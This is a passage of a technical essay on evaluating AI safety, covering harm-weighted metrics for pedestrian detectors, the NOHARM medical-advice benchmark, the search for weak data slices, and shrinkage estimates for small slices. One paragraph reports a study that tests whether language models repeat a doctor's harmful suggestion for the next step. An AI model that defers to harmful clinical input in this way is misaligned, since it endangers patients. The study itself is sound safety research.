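In two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error, so most of the errors in a standard score may matter little for safety. These percentages depend on the thresholds and come from recorded drives, in which the car could not react to its own mistakes. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth examining but say it does not replace tests in which the car responds.

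This design usefully keeps missed objects and false alarms on separate scales, so nobody has to decide how much needless braking is as bad as a missed pedestrian. But required braking does not account for who would be hit or how badly they would be hurt.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) account for injury in *EPSM* by giving each object a weight equal to its criticality (how necessary it is to detect the object to avoid danger) multiplied by the severity of a possible collision. Both factors range from 0 to 1, and Gamerdinger and colleagues compare the approach to integrity levels. Any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres at normal walking speed gets the maximum criticality, because people on foot can change direction suddenly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this idea with a metric that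 focuses on how uncertain such movements are.

For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents, which uses the car's speed V and the pedestrian's age A. The model's chance of death is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012 × V² − 0.0525 × A))

With V at 50 km/h, this gives about 1% for an eight-year-old, 5% for a 40-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. After a conversion that also uses the chance of serious injury, the child's severity score is about 0.50 and the 80-year-old's is about 0.74, so missing the child counts for less than missing the 80-year-old when both are equally close.

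The accident model does not support a weight of 50 for children based on age alone. An engineer could still defend a high weight by arguing that a child who appears from behind a parked car leaves no time to brake, so a miss is more likely to end in a collision at full speed. Someone might also give a child's death more weight because the child loses more years of life. Crash data could test the first reason, but the second is a value judgement, so a report should state which one it relies on.

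Gamerdinger and colleagues also wanted to stop many good detections from hiding one dangerous miss. They multiply the worst object's weight by 16 and the second worst by 4 before averaging. Suppose a car should detect ten pedestrians, all with criticality 1 and severity 0.7, and only missed pedestrians lower the score. Missing one would give a score of 0.93 with a plain average and 0.60 with the multipliers. But with the multipliers, a second miss would lower the score only to 0.50, and a third to 0.475. The rule makes the first miss very visible but makes later ones look minor, even though each could kill someone.

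An older metric goes further, because one dangerous miss can reduce the score to 0 no matter how many other objects the detector finds. In a street scene described in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the car could have hit. The score can't go below 0, so it would not distinguish this detector from one that missed everything.

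### NOHARM and the severity of medical advice

Medicine has the most detailed severity-graded evaluation of AI so far. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm could result if a doctor followed an AI system's advice exactly. They built 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

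Each case has a list of actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. An error counts as severe harm if the action is rated 1 or 9, moderate harm if it is rated 2 or 8, and mild harm if it is rated 3 or 7.

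The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so an evaluation that checked only whether each recommendation was correct would have missed most of them. Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, which is a useful comparison for a patient who can't see a specialist soon.

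These percentages are not rates of injury. Most doctors would not follow the advice blindly, and the automatic grader often scored an action as omitted when the system had only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which some systems may not have treated as part of the task.

Alongside the rates, Wu and colleagues calculated a single score with weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. In an invented case, omitting one action would cause severe harm, omitting either of two others would cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining four would cause mild harm. A system that recommends everything except the first action covers six of the seven, or 86%. Its weighted coverage is only (2 × 8 + 4 × 1) / 44, or 45%, because the omitted action carries 24 of the 44 points.

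Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 to keep the ranking of the systems stable, not from data on patients. They tried many sets of weights, looked for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking, and took the lowest weights that met their target for stability. This is a good answer to the worry that slightly different weights would have produced a different winner. But it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a hospital that thinks the right figure is 500 should not rely on the score.

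Wu and colleagues also used the score in a randomised study of 101 doctors. The doctors did better with AI help than without it, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

### When experts disagree about severity

Wu and colleagues report that the three doctors' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they counted ratings within two points of each other as agreeing. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that doctors agree on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how harmful it would be not to do it. A stricter count, which allowed one doctor to differ by a single point, gave 84%.

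Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of severe harm are noisy. They count an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise move it to a lower class. This protects a system from one unusually strict doctor, but it also makes severe errors look rarer. If each doctor recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so only 51% of the time. Nearly half of the severe errors would then get a weight of 8 instead of 24. A safety report could publish the count under both a unanimous rule and a majority rule, so that readers can see how much the choice affects the result.

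Replacing the doctors with language models does not remove the disagreement. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a panel of language models that scores medical answers on several kinds of harm, with 99,715 scores in total, or 35 for each of 2,849 answers. It cites an earlier finding that agreement between language models on such scores was about 0.04 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, barely above chance. Averaging the panel's scores can reduce the effect of random differences between models, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

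The automatic grader in NOHARM did much better. Its agreement with doctors had a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the doctors' agreement with each other. The tasks were different, which probably explains most of the gap between the graders. NOHARM's grader only had to decide whether an answer included an action, because doctors had already rated how harmful each error would be. For a safety evaluation, it seems right for people to grade severity in advance and for software to match the results to their grades.

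*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses human grades in a similar way. The researchers gave language models clinical cases that included a doctor's harmful suggestion for the next step, to test whether the models would repeat it and whether they were better at resisting the most dangerous suggestions. Clinicians sorted each suggestion into one of five classes, from no harm to death. Two clinicians graded some of the suggestions, which let the researchers measure agreement. One of the measures they used penalises large disagreements more than small ones, which suits severity grades because confusing "mild" with "death" is worse than confusing "mild" with "moderate". The researchers also published every suggestion with its final grade, so anyone who disagrees can regrade them and recalculate the results.

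### Publishing the parts beside the total

Most of the problems with weights come from publishing the total alone. A report on the pedestrian detector could give the exposure, unweighted miss rate and harm weight for every slice, with the reasons for each weight. Readers would then see that the update raised the miss rate for children from 20% to 40%, whatever weight the developer preferred. Readers with different values could substitute their own weights and recalculate the total.

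The developer should also report the weights at which the conclusion changes. In the example, the update reduces expected harm only if the weight for children is below 12.25. Before the update, children are the slice with the most expected harm if their weight is above 24.5, and they account for more than half of the total if it is above 34. These thresholds are more useful than a single total because readers don't have to agree on an exact weight. They only have to decide whether missing a child is more than about 12 times as bad as missing an adult by day, which most people would probably find easier.

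The same check should cover exposure. If children behind parked cars make up 0.2% of pedestrians instead of 0.1%, the expected harm to them doubles, just as it would if their harm weight doubled. Exposure estimates for rare situations may easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Reporting errors by severity class avoids some of the value judgements. NOHARM's range of 2.9% to 24.6%, for example, counts only cases with a potentially severe error, so it doesn't depend on the weights of 1, 8 and 24. Someone still has to decide which errors are severe, but not how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error. A carmaker could likewise report misses separately according to whether they would probably have led to a death, a serious injury, a minor injury or no injury, so that a fall in minor injuries couldn't hide a rise in deaths.

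Even a complete report like this can only expose a bad trade, not prevent it. A developer could publish the 40% miss rate for children, point to the lower total and release the update anyway. Preventing that requires a minimum standard for the children's slice that improvements for adults cannot offset.

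## Which combinations of conditions to test and report

A minimum standard can protect children who step out from behind parked cars only if someone tests that combination of conditions. Separate results for children and for partly hidden pedestrians are not enough, because two conditions together can cause many more errors than we would expect from their separate effects.

### When two effects do not simply add up

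*Gender Shades* contains a clear example. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Its error rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for darker-skinned men and 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women. If the effects of skin tone and gender simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been

0.0% + 6.0% + 1.7% = 7.7%

Buolamwini and Gebru measured 20.8%. The same prediction is even further off for the other two classifiers:

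| Classifier | Lighter-skinned men | Added for darker skin | Added for women | Predicted for darker-skinned women | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | +6.0 | +1.7 | 7.7% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | −0.1 | +5.2 | 5.9% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | +11.7 | +6.8 | 18.8% | 34.7% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even Microsoft's gap of 13 points is more than four times its standard error. Correcting the probable mistake in the Face++ rate for lighter-skinned women would raise that prediction only to about 10%.

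The baseline could also multiply ratios instead of adding differences. IBM's error rate was 40 times as high for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, and about 24 times as high for lighter-skinned women. Multiplying these ratios would predict an error rate above 100% for darker-skinned women, so by that standard the classifier did better than expected. But the ratios are unreliable because they depend on roughly one misclassified lighter-skinned man. Adding also suits safety better, because a difference in miss rates translates directly into a number of people missed.

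An engineer can't work out the miss rate for partly hidden children at night from separate results for children, partly hidden pedestrians and pedestrians at night.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose the engineer lists ten conditions that could affect a pedestrian detector: night, rain, fog, a dirty lens, oncoming headlights, a child, dark clothing, a partly hidden body, crouching, and carrying a large object. Each is either present or absent. The number of possible slices depends on how many conditions a slice specifies:

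| Conditions specified | Calculation | Slices |
|---|---|---:|
| All ten | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Exactly two | 45 pairs × 4 | 180 |
| One, two or three | 20 + 180 + 960 | 1,160 |
| Any number from one to ten | 3¹⁰ − 1 | 59,048 |

The last row uses powers of three because a slice can require each condition, exclude it or leave it open. The subtraction removes the combination that leaves all ten open, since that is the whole test set.

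If the engineer has 5,000 test images and spreads them evenly over the 1,024 full combinations, each combination gets about five. Real images would be spread much less evenly. If each condition appeared independently in 10% of the images, about 1,740 images would have none of the conditions, and the 848 combinations with four or more conditions present would have about 64 images in total. Even three attributes can produce tiny groups. Herlihy and colleagues used three attributes to divide a test set of 5,000 patients into 32 groups, and found that 8 of them had fewer than ten people.

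The worst results in such a table would mostly be due to chance. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians under every combination, and each combination has five images. About 98 of the 1,024 cells would still contain at least one miss, and each of those cells would show a miss rate of 20% or more.

### Slice Finder and the problem of stopping early

One way to cope is to use software that searches the combinations and reports only the most serious problems. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that compares the errors in each slice with those in the rest of the data. It measures the difference as an effect size:

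effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss in the rest) / √(variance in the slice + variance in the rest)

Loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The search has four steps:

1. Slice Finder starts with slices that specify one condition, such as "night".
2. It selects those whose effect size reaches a threshold that the user sets, and sorts them with the largest slices first.
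3. It tests whether each selected slice is significantly worse than the rest of the data.
4. It reports the slices that pass and does not divide them further. It divides the others by adding a condition and repeats the process, until it has found as many slices as the user requested.

The third step needs a safeguard because testing many slices produces false alarms. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Slice Finder uses a false-alarm budget that grows when a slice's result is statistically significant and shrinks when it isn't.

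Chung and colleagues favour large slices because small ones have little effect on a model's overall performance. Among slices defined by the same number of conditions, they list the larger ones first. When they tested a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the first slice listed was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 cases. The top five also included a slice of 67 people who all had the same capital gain.

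The more serious problem for safety is that Slice Finder stops dividing a slice once it has reported it, which can hide a subgroup with worse results. In Microsoft's results from *Gender Shades*, the slice "darker skin" has an effect size of about 0.50 if each misclassified face counts as a loss of 1. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in several experiments, so Slice Finder would report this slice but never report darker-skinned women, whose effect size is about 0.60. Similarly, a developer might learn that the detector does badly at night without learning that it misses nearly everyone who is crouching in the dark.

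### SliceLine and the price of being small

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also object that this rule could hide the slices with the largest errors. Their program keeps dividing slices and ranks them by a score that combines error and size:

score = a × (error rate of slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − a) × (n / size of slice − 1)

Here n is the number of test cases, and a, which is at most 1, sets how much the error rate matters compared with size. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that score above zero and meet a minimum size. By default, the minimum is 32 cases or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger.

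SliceLine can search quickly because adding a condition to a slice can only remove cases from it. If only 20 images show a crouching person in fog, no more than 20 can show a crouching child in fog. If 20 is below the minimum slice size, SliceLine can discard "crouching in fog" and every more specific version without checking each one. For each remaining slice, it calculates the highest score that any further division could achieve, and discards the slice if that score cannot be higher than those of the slices already found. On a dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 75.6 million one-condition slices met the minimum size.

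Rearranging the formula reveals how much the score favours large slices. A slice scores above zero only if

share of all errors − share of all cases > ((1 − a) / a) × (1 − share of all cases)

With a = 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, a very small slice must contain more than about 5% of all errors to score above zero. With a = 0.5, which they describe as balanced, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more than 100% of the errors. Anyone who uses SliceLine should therefore check this setting before concluding that a model has no weak slices.

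In the earlier example, children stepping out from behind parked cars make up 0.1% of pedestrians, and the detector misses 20% of them. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians with the same mix would include ten such children, and the detector would miss two. Those two would be about 6.5% of all misses, enough to give the slice a positive score with a = 0.95. But SliceLine would still discard the slice because it has fewer than the minimum of 100 pedestrians.

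A minimum slice size makes sense because two misses out of ten is weak evidence about the true rate. But a reader may take a slice's absence from the results as a sign that it is safe. The developer could avoid this by staging a few hundred scenes with children to bring the slice above the minimum. SliceLine accepts any non-negative error measure, so the developer could also weight each miss by its likely harm.

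### Thousands of slices from HiBug2

More recent tools also generate the list of conditions. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used a GPT model to suggest image attributes, including background clutter and sharpness as well as properties of the main object, and then to label every image with them. HiBug2 searches combinations in much the same way as SliceLine but discards only slices with fewer than ten images. In the main experiments, each slice combined three attributes, and a slice counted as an error slice if performance on it was at least 0.2 below overall performance.

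For detectors of cars and pedestrians, this produced between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices per model. No engineer could investigate thousands of slices one by one, and many must overlap. Some are probably false alarms. If a classifier is right 78% of the time on every kind of image, a random slice of ten images still has about a 5% chance of scoring far enough below average to count as an error slice.

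The slices were nevertheless useful for improving models. Adding training images chosen from the worst slices raised the accuracy of an image classifier from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%. A developer can tolerate some false alarms for this purpose, because they only waste some data.

Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by an average of 86% among four object detectors, but only 31% among three image classifiers. They suggest that the detectors share failures because some objects are inherently hard to detect. A carmaker that installs a second detector as a backup should therefore not assume that the two will fail on different pedestrians.

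HiBug2 also has methods for predicting weak slices that the test set does not contain. One replaces a label in a known error slice with the most similar alternative. Another prompts the GPT model for combinations likely to cause errors. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall performance, depending on the task and method. These predictions could help a safety team decide which scenes to stage next.

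### Auditing a whole family of groups

Fairness researchers approach the same problem by setting a standard for a large family of groups at once. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race. Separate audits by race and sex would not reveal the disparity, just as separate hiring figures would not have revealed it in the General Motors case.

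Their standard, subgroup fairness, covers every group in a family that the auditor chooses, such as all groups that can be described by combining protected attributes. They define it for acceptance rates and false positive rates, but a version for miss rates has the same form:

(group's share of real cases) × |group's miss rate − overall miss rate| ≤ tolerance

An auditor can avoid calculating this for every group by recording which cases the system got wrong and training a second model to predict those errors from the attributes alone. If some group in the family has a large enough disparity, its members' attributes help predict the errors. The cases where the second model predicts an error form a group worth checking.

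Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group that violates the standard is equivalent to a learning problem that is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple families of groups. Auditors therefore have to use learning methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. If they find a group and confirm the disparity on new data, they have evidence that it is real, but finding no such group does not prove that none exists.

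Multiplying by the group's share makes sense for fairness to a population, because the product measures the group's extra errors relative to the whole population. The weighting also avoids requiring accurate figures for groups too small for any test set to provide them. An injustice to a few people still matters, but the standard at least prevents a developer from hiding one that affects many.

For hazards, the same weighting by group size can hide a severe failure in a small group. In the pedestrian example, the product for adults at night is 4.9% × 1.69 percentage points, or about 0.083 points. For children behind parked cars it is 0.1% × 19.7 points, or about 0.020 points, so they rank lower even though their miss rate is ten times as high. If the tolerance were 0.1 points, a detector that missed every one of these children would still pass.

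Also multiplying by harm per failure could rank the children first, but the ranking would then depend on the same contestable weights as expected harm does.

### Covering every pair in six tests

Software testers face a similar explosion, because one program can have dozens of settings. Many faults depend on only one or two settings, so testers often use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every possible pair of values appears at least once. For the ten conditions on the engineer's list, six tests are enough to cover all 180 pairs:

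| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Rain | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Fog | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Dirty lens | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Oncoming headlights | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| Child | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Dark clothing | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
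| Partly hidden | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Crouching | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Carrying a large object | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

Test 1 has none of the conditions, so it covers the case where both are absent for every pair of conditions. Each condition is present in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of conditions appears together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair also appears at least once without the other.

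An ordinary program usually either fails every time with a given input and settings or never does, so one run per test is enough. A detector is different because no two scenes are identical. It may miss one crouching pedestrian in fog and detect the next. If it misses 2% of such people, a single image has only a 2% chance of exposing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester needs

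number of images ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − miss rate)

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, a tester needs 149 images if the miss rate is 2% and 14 if it is 20%. The images should show different people and streets, because near-duplicates add little information. At 149 images each, the six tests need 894 images, compared with 26,820 for testing the 180 pairs separately. Estimating the miss rate takes more images than seeing one miss.

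Covering arrays have an advantage for safety because they include rare pairs of conditions as well as common ones. However, covering every pair does not cover every combination of three. The six tests above never include a partly hidden child at night. Any three conditions have eight possible combinations, so six tests must omit at least two. Twelve tests can cover every combination of three, but they would still miss some combinations of four.

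A failure can also be hard to explain. Each of tests 2 to 6 includes six of the ten conditions, so the tester would have to remove them one at a time to find the cause. Covering arrays are a good way to look for unexpected interactions, but they give a combination that could kill someone the same priority as one that probably wouldn't.

### Choosing combinations from the hazard

Hazard analysis can identify combinations as well as single conditions if engineers ask which conditions could together cause a harmful event or remove the last chance to avoid it. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, darkness would make the visible part of the body harder to detect, and a running child would leave the car less time to brake. So "partly hidden child at night" is an obvious slice to test, however few such children appear in the existing data.

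The same reasoning removes many combinations. Engineers may not need to test carrying a large object in the rain separately if they can't find a way for the rain to make the object more dangerous. A few dozen well-chosen slices could then replace most of the 59,048. Each would also come with a reason that a reviewer could challenge, unlike a slice reported only because it met a minimum size.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with automated search. The method starts with attributes that safety experts might use to describe an operating domain, such as clothing colour and how much of a pedestrian is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels the test images with these attributes, and a modified version of SliceLine then searches for weak slices defined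 by one or two of them.

The first experiment used 202,599 photographs of celebrities that already had human labels. An image classifier failed to recognise the subject as a person in 5.6% of the photographs. It failed for 44% of people labelled as wearing a hat and not bald, and for 69% of those labelled as women in hats. In many of the failures, it labelled the photograph as an artefact, probably because of the hat.

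CLIP's labels made the problem look much smaller. The failure rate was only 38% among the photographs CLIP labelled as women in hats, because many of them did not show women in hats. Label errors become more serious as a slice combines more conditions. If two labels are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, both are right only 64% of the time.

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by having people check 60 images per attribute to estimate how often each label is right. In the simplest version, the corrected error rate is

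(E₁ × q₀ − E₀ × (1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

E₁ and E₀ are the error rates for images with and without the label, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of those two sets that CLIP labelled correctly. The correction raised the estimate for women in hats from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true 69%. It can also overshoot. For people in hats without beards, it gave an estimate of 69% when the true rate was 51%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, but the researchers found that this is not always true. A blurred pedestrian, for example, could easily cause both to make a mistake.

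They then tested a pedestrian detector on photographs taken from vehicles. Its error rate was about 5.7% overall, but an estimated 22% on one of the five highest-ranked slices, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. Before the search, the researchers had removed pedestrians who appeared small, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the results. This helped them find other weaknesses, but like the earlier 50-pixel minimum, it may exclude nearby children, whom a safety team would need to test separately.

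Engineers can still combine only the conditions they think of, and Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. An engineer who listed "night" and "dark clothing" but not "reflective strips" could have tested every combination of the listed conditions without finding the Honda's failure.

An algorithm that groups errors without a preset list of conditions might find such surprises. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested one called DOMINO, whose top slice contained 64% of the classifier's failures. They found that its descriptions could be too generic to identify what made a slice distinctive. An engineer who received a slice with such a description would know that something was wrong but not which pictures to collect.

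Developers should use hazard analysis to decide which combinations they must report for safety, because a potentially fatal combination should be reported however small the slice or rare the conditions. They can then use covering arrays and automated search to look for interactions that the engineers did not expect. If a search finds a new weak slice, they should test it again on fresh data, because the slice with the worst result out of thousands probably performs better than that result suggests.

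The developer should also publish the minimum slice size, the number of slices searched and the required combinations that lack data. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a search found no weak slices because the detector works well everywhere or because every dangerous slice was below the minimum size.

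## Estimating failure rates when a slice has few examples

Engineers who report every dangerous combination will have very few test cases in some slices. Fairness evaluators have the same problem. Herlihy and colleagues divided 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by sex, age, and race or ethnicity, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 members. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic.

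Miss rates are even harder to estimate, because they are calculated only from the real cases. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which evaluates models that predict whether hospital patients will die, includes a group of at least 100 patients with only five deaths. One more missed death would raise that group's miss rate by 20 percentage points.

An evaluator can leave out groups with few examples, merge them into "other", collect more data, or borrow data by using results from related groups to improve a small group's estimate. Borrowing usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but it may not be worthwhile for safety if it makes the estimate for the most dangerous slice worse.

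### Structured regression step by step

The method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, structured regression, starts by treating each group's measured rate as its true rate plus noise:

Z_a = μ_a + noise

Z_a is the rate for group a in the test data, and μ_a is the rate the evaluator would find with unlimited data. The difference between them is noise with a variance of roughly σ² / n_a, where n_a is the number of cases in the group. The noise variance for a group of 6 patients is therefore 100 times that for a group of 600. Herlihy and colleagues estimate σ² from all the groups together, because six patients are too few to estimate it reliably.

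The next step is to describe each group by features that it shares with others. For Hispanic women over 80, the estimate is a sum:

estimate = common rate + Hispanic term + women's term + over-80 term + clinical terms + the group's own term

Every Hispanic patient in the test set contributes to the Hispanic term, and every woman to the women's term. The clinical terms use group averages, such as the average number of emergency visits in the previous year. The group's own term applies only to that group, so the estimate can match the group's measured rate exactly.

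A computer then finds the terms that make this quantity as small as possible:

sum over all groups of (estimate − Z_a)² / σ_a² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the terms, except the common rate)

Here σ_a² is the variance of the noise for group a. The first part grows as estimates move away from the measured rates, and it gives large groups more weight because their rates are less noisy. The second part is the lasso penalty, which grows as any term moves away from zero. Every group keeps its separate rate if λ is zero, but if λ is very large, all the terms become zero and every group gets a common rate. Herlihy and colleagues chose a value between these extremes by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the terms on nine tenths of the data and checking them on the rest.

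The penalty affects small groups most. If the other terms stay fixed, a group's own term remains at exactly zero until its measured rate differs from the rest of the sum by more than

λ × σ² / (2 × n_a)

The difference must therefore be 100 times as large for a group of six as for a group of 600. In practice, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 will come almost entirely from data on other people.

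### Results on the hospital data

Herlihy and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of a large hospital dataset to predict which patients would return within 30 days. To have true rates to check their estimates against, they treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the whole population and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from it. In their scenario, the hospital refers the 20% of patients with the highest risk scores for extra care, so a miss is a patient who returns without having been referred.

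Structured regression gave substantially more accurate estimates than separate rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods performed about as well. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Another method, which models the risk scores, produced narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

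These coverage figures are averages over all 32 groups. If 95% of the intervals contain the true value, the intervals that miss it may be spread evenly across the groups, or they may belong to the same one or two groups every time. The latter would be a serious problem if those groups were at greatest risk.

### Testing for extra harm at intersections

The classifiers in *Gender Shades* failed on darker-skinned women more often than the separate effects of skin tone and gender could explain. Herlihy and colleagues formally test for this kind of extra harm by fitting two models, one with only separate terms for race and gender and another that also has terms for their combinations. A goodness-of-fit test then estimates how likely the second model's improvement in fit would be if the combinations had no effect of their own.

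They tried this on 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers from the evaluation of five commercial speech recognisers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that combinations of race and gender mattered (p < 0.001). That evidence disappeared when they averaged the recordings for each speaker, and separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results.

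Near-duplicate images cause the same problem in tests of pedestrian detectors. Thirty video frames of one child crossing a road are closer to one independent case than to thirty.

On the hospital data, the tests showed differences between groups in accuracy and in how often the model referred patients, but no detectable difference in miss rates (p = 0.47 for adding race, age and sex). Herlihy and colleagues warn that the miss-rate result is not evidence of equal performance. The intervals for the miss rates were wide enough to suggest that the samples were too small. Anyone who reports "no significant difference between slices" in a safety report should therefore also give the intervals.

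### How shrinkage can hide a dangerous slice

Statisticians use the word "shrinkage" for moving a noisy estimate towards the value that related groups suggest. Empirical Bayes, one of the older methods in the hospital experiment, is easy to calculate by hand. It assumes that the true rates of all the slices follow a bell curve around an overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + w × (slice's rate − overall rate)

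w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across slices, and w is the share of the slice's difference that the estimate keeps.

As an invented example, consider a pedestrian detector with an overall miss rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between slices. It misses 6 of the 20 children in the slice "child stepping out from behind a parked car", or 30%. At the overall rate, the variance for 20 cases is 0.05 × 0.95 / 20 = 0.002375, so

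w = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.002375) = 0.27

estimate = 5% + 0.27 × 25 points = about 12%

A report that gave only this estimate would have listed the miss rate as 12% instead of the observed 30%. That would be hard to defend, because a detector with a true miss rate of 12% would miss six or more of 20 children only about one time in 40. The estimate is so low because, on the bell curve the formula uses, a true rate of 30% would be more than eight standard deviations above the overall rate, so most of the difference is treated as bad luck. But engineers choose hazard slices because the conditions are unlike ordinary driving, so it is risky to assume that their miss rates are similar to those of other slices.

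The method can still be better on average. For example, a report might have 100 slices with 20 cases each, where 99 slices have a true miss rate of 5% and one has a true miss rate of 30%. Applying the same shrinkage to every slice would reduce the mean squared error across the slices by about 80%. But the mean squared error for the slice with the 30% rate would more than triple, and its estimate would average about 12%.

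Published results for these methods are mostly averages of this kind. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated how accurately language models answer questions on different topics. Empirical Bayes reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with separate rates, and its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. That helps in judging a model's overall knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the estimate for the model's worst topic improved.

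Evaluators can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) did this with a model that predicts income from US census data. In small samples, using results from other states typically halved the error of the estimates, and it helped in all but two of the 50 states and territories tested. A carmaker could combine test results from several cities in the same way.

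Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method biases results towards less disparity and could lead to "overly optimistic conclusions about fairness". They advise evaluators to examine confidence intervals as well as estimates. This helps only if the intervals don't depend on the same doubtful assumption as the estimates. In the example with the children, the bell-curve model gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 17%, so an evaluator who checked it would not learn that 30% was also plausible.

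Shrinkage is harder to notice when it is part of the metric. *MESD* (2026) proposes a measure of whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable for different groups. The measure shrinks each group's result before combining them into a score. A group keeps n / (n + λ) of its difference from the average, where n is its size and λ is a number the evaluator chooses. The formula for the children has the same form, with λ at about 53. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell how much of a small group's problem the shrinkage removed, so the evaluator should also publish the original counts.

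### What the slice's own data can support

An upper confidence bound avoids borrowing altogether. The exact 95% bound is the highest true miss rate at which a test would still have a 5% chance of producing so few misses. With no misses in n cases, it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table compares this bound with the shrunk estimate for three possible results:

| Misses in the slice | Observed rate | Shrunk estimate | 95% upper bound from the slice alone |
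|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 11.9% | 50.8% |
| 150 of 500 | 30% | 27.6% | 33.6% |

With 500 cases, shrinkage makes little difference. With 20, the choice of method can decide whether the detector appears safe.

An upper bound of 51% means that 20 cases are too few to rule out that the detector misses half the children, not that it probably does. The six misses also give a 95% lower bound of about 14%, so the shrunk estimate of 12% is below the lowest rate that the slice's own data reasonably support.

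The row with no misses may matter more in practice, because a developer is more likely to claim that such a slice is safe. If the highest acceptable miss rate were 5%, the shrunk estimate of 3.6% would seem low enough, but it relies on pedestrians in other slices. The results for the 20 children alone are consistent with a miss rate as high as almost 14%. Getting that upper bound below 5% would take at least 59 cases without a miss.

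The bound makes every small slice look bad, even one where the detector works perfectly. It is more accurate to call such a slice untested than dangerous.

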